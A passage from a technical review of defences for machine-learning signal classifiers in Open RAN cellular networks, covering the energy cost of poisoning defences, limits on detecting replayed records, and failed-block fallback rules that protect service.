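Defences also use energy, which few studies measure. Losada, Luo-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks*, measured it for a defence against poisoned training data, which is a different threat from perturbed inputs. The defence splits the data into parts, trains a separate model on each and lets the models vote. Increasing the number of models from 15 to 500 raised the energy used in training by over 200 watt-hours, or more than 10%, and lowered accuracy from about 80% to 50%. The experiment used photographs instead of radio signals and did not measure the energy of an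 undefended model, so it can't show how much energy defending a wireless classifier would take.

Detection also has a limit that no amount of computing can remove. For any detector that examines only the stored record,

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ D

where D is the total variation distance between altered and genuine records, a measure that runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). If an attacker replaces jammed records with saved clean ones that follow the same distribution as new clean records, D is zero. The detector then flags the replacements no more often than it flags genuine clean records.

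In CITADEL's tests, when an attacker controlled the gateway between the two stages, replayed data escaped detection 93.7% of the time and random changes at most 13.5%. Bouferroum and colleagues recommend attaching a single-use cryptographic number to each window so that the receiving computer can reject replays.

Another defence is to compare the record with data the attacker does not control. Gajjar and colleagues suggest monitoring the shared database and the behaviour of installed apps, but tested neither. Aizikovich and colleagues paired their traffic-steering attack with a detector for reports that do not fit the wider network.

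### Protecting the service without repairing the classifier

Denying a malicious xApp write access to the classifier's input stops it from perturbing or replaying inputs, whatever the classifier's weaknesses. This defence does not stop perturbations that arrive by radio, or attacks by an app that needs write access to do its work.

The fallback rule described earlier, which restores adaptive MCS when too many blocks fail, can be fast and reliable. The base station should use its own count of failed blocks, not the copy in the shared database, which the attacker may have edited. Suppose 10% of blocks normally fail, and 90% fail when a jammer is transmitting and the MCS is fixed at its highest value. If failures are independent, a rule that triggers on at least 10 failures in 20 blocks would miss the jammer less than once in a million times. At 1,000 blocks per second, it would react in 20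 milliseconds. If it checked separate groups of 20 blocks, it would trigger by mistake about once every 47 minutes, which would only cause a short period of ordinary link adaptation.

Restricting the permitted actions limits the harm even if every label is wrong. If the service from the best and worst permitted actions differs by at most B in every radio condition, wrong labels cannot reduce average service by more than B. In the earlier invented example, B is 4 Mbps, the throughput lost when a missed jammer leaves the fixed MCS in use. The failed-block rule removes nearly all of that loss, so B falls to about 1 Mbps, the throughput lost by using adaptive MCS on a clean channel.

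The Open RAN attack studies tested neither measure, although Hoffmann and colleagues' block-error detector shows that a controller can act on failed blocks alone. These safeguards work best where ordinary link adaptation is enough. If the network has to change frequency or leave part of the band empty, it still needs a classifier or another measurement of the spectrum, and protecting that input matters more.
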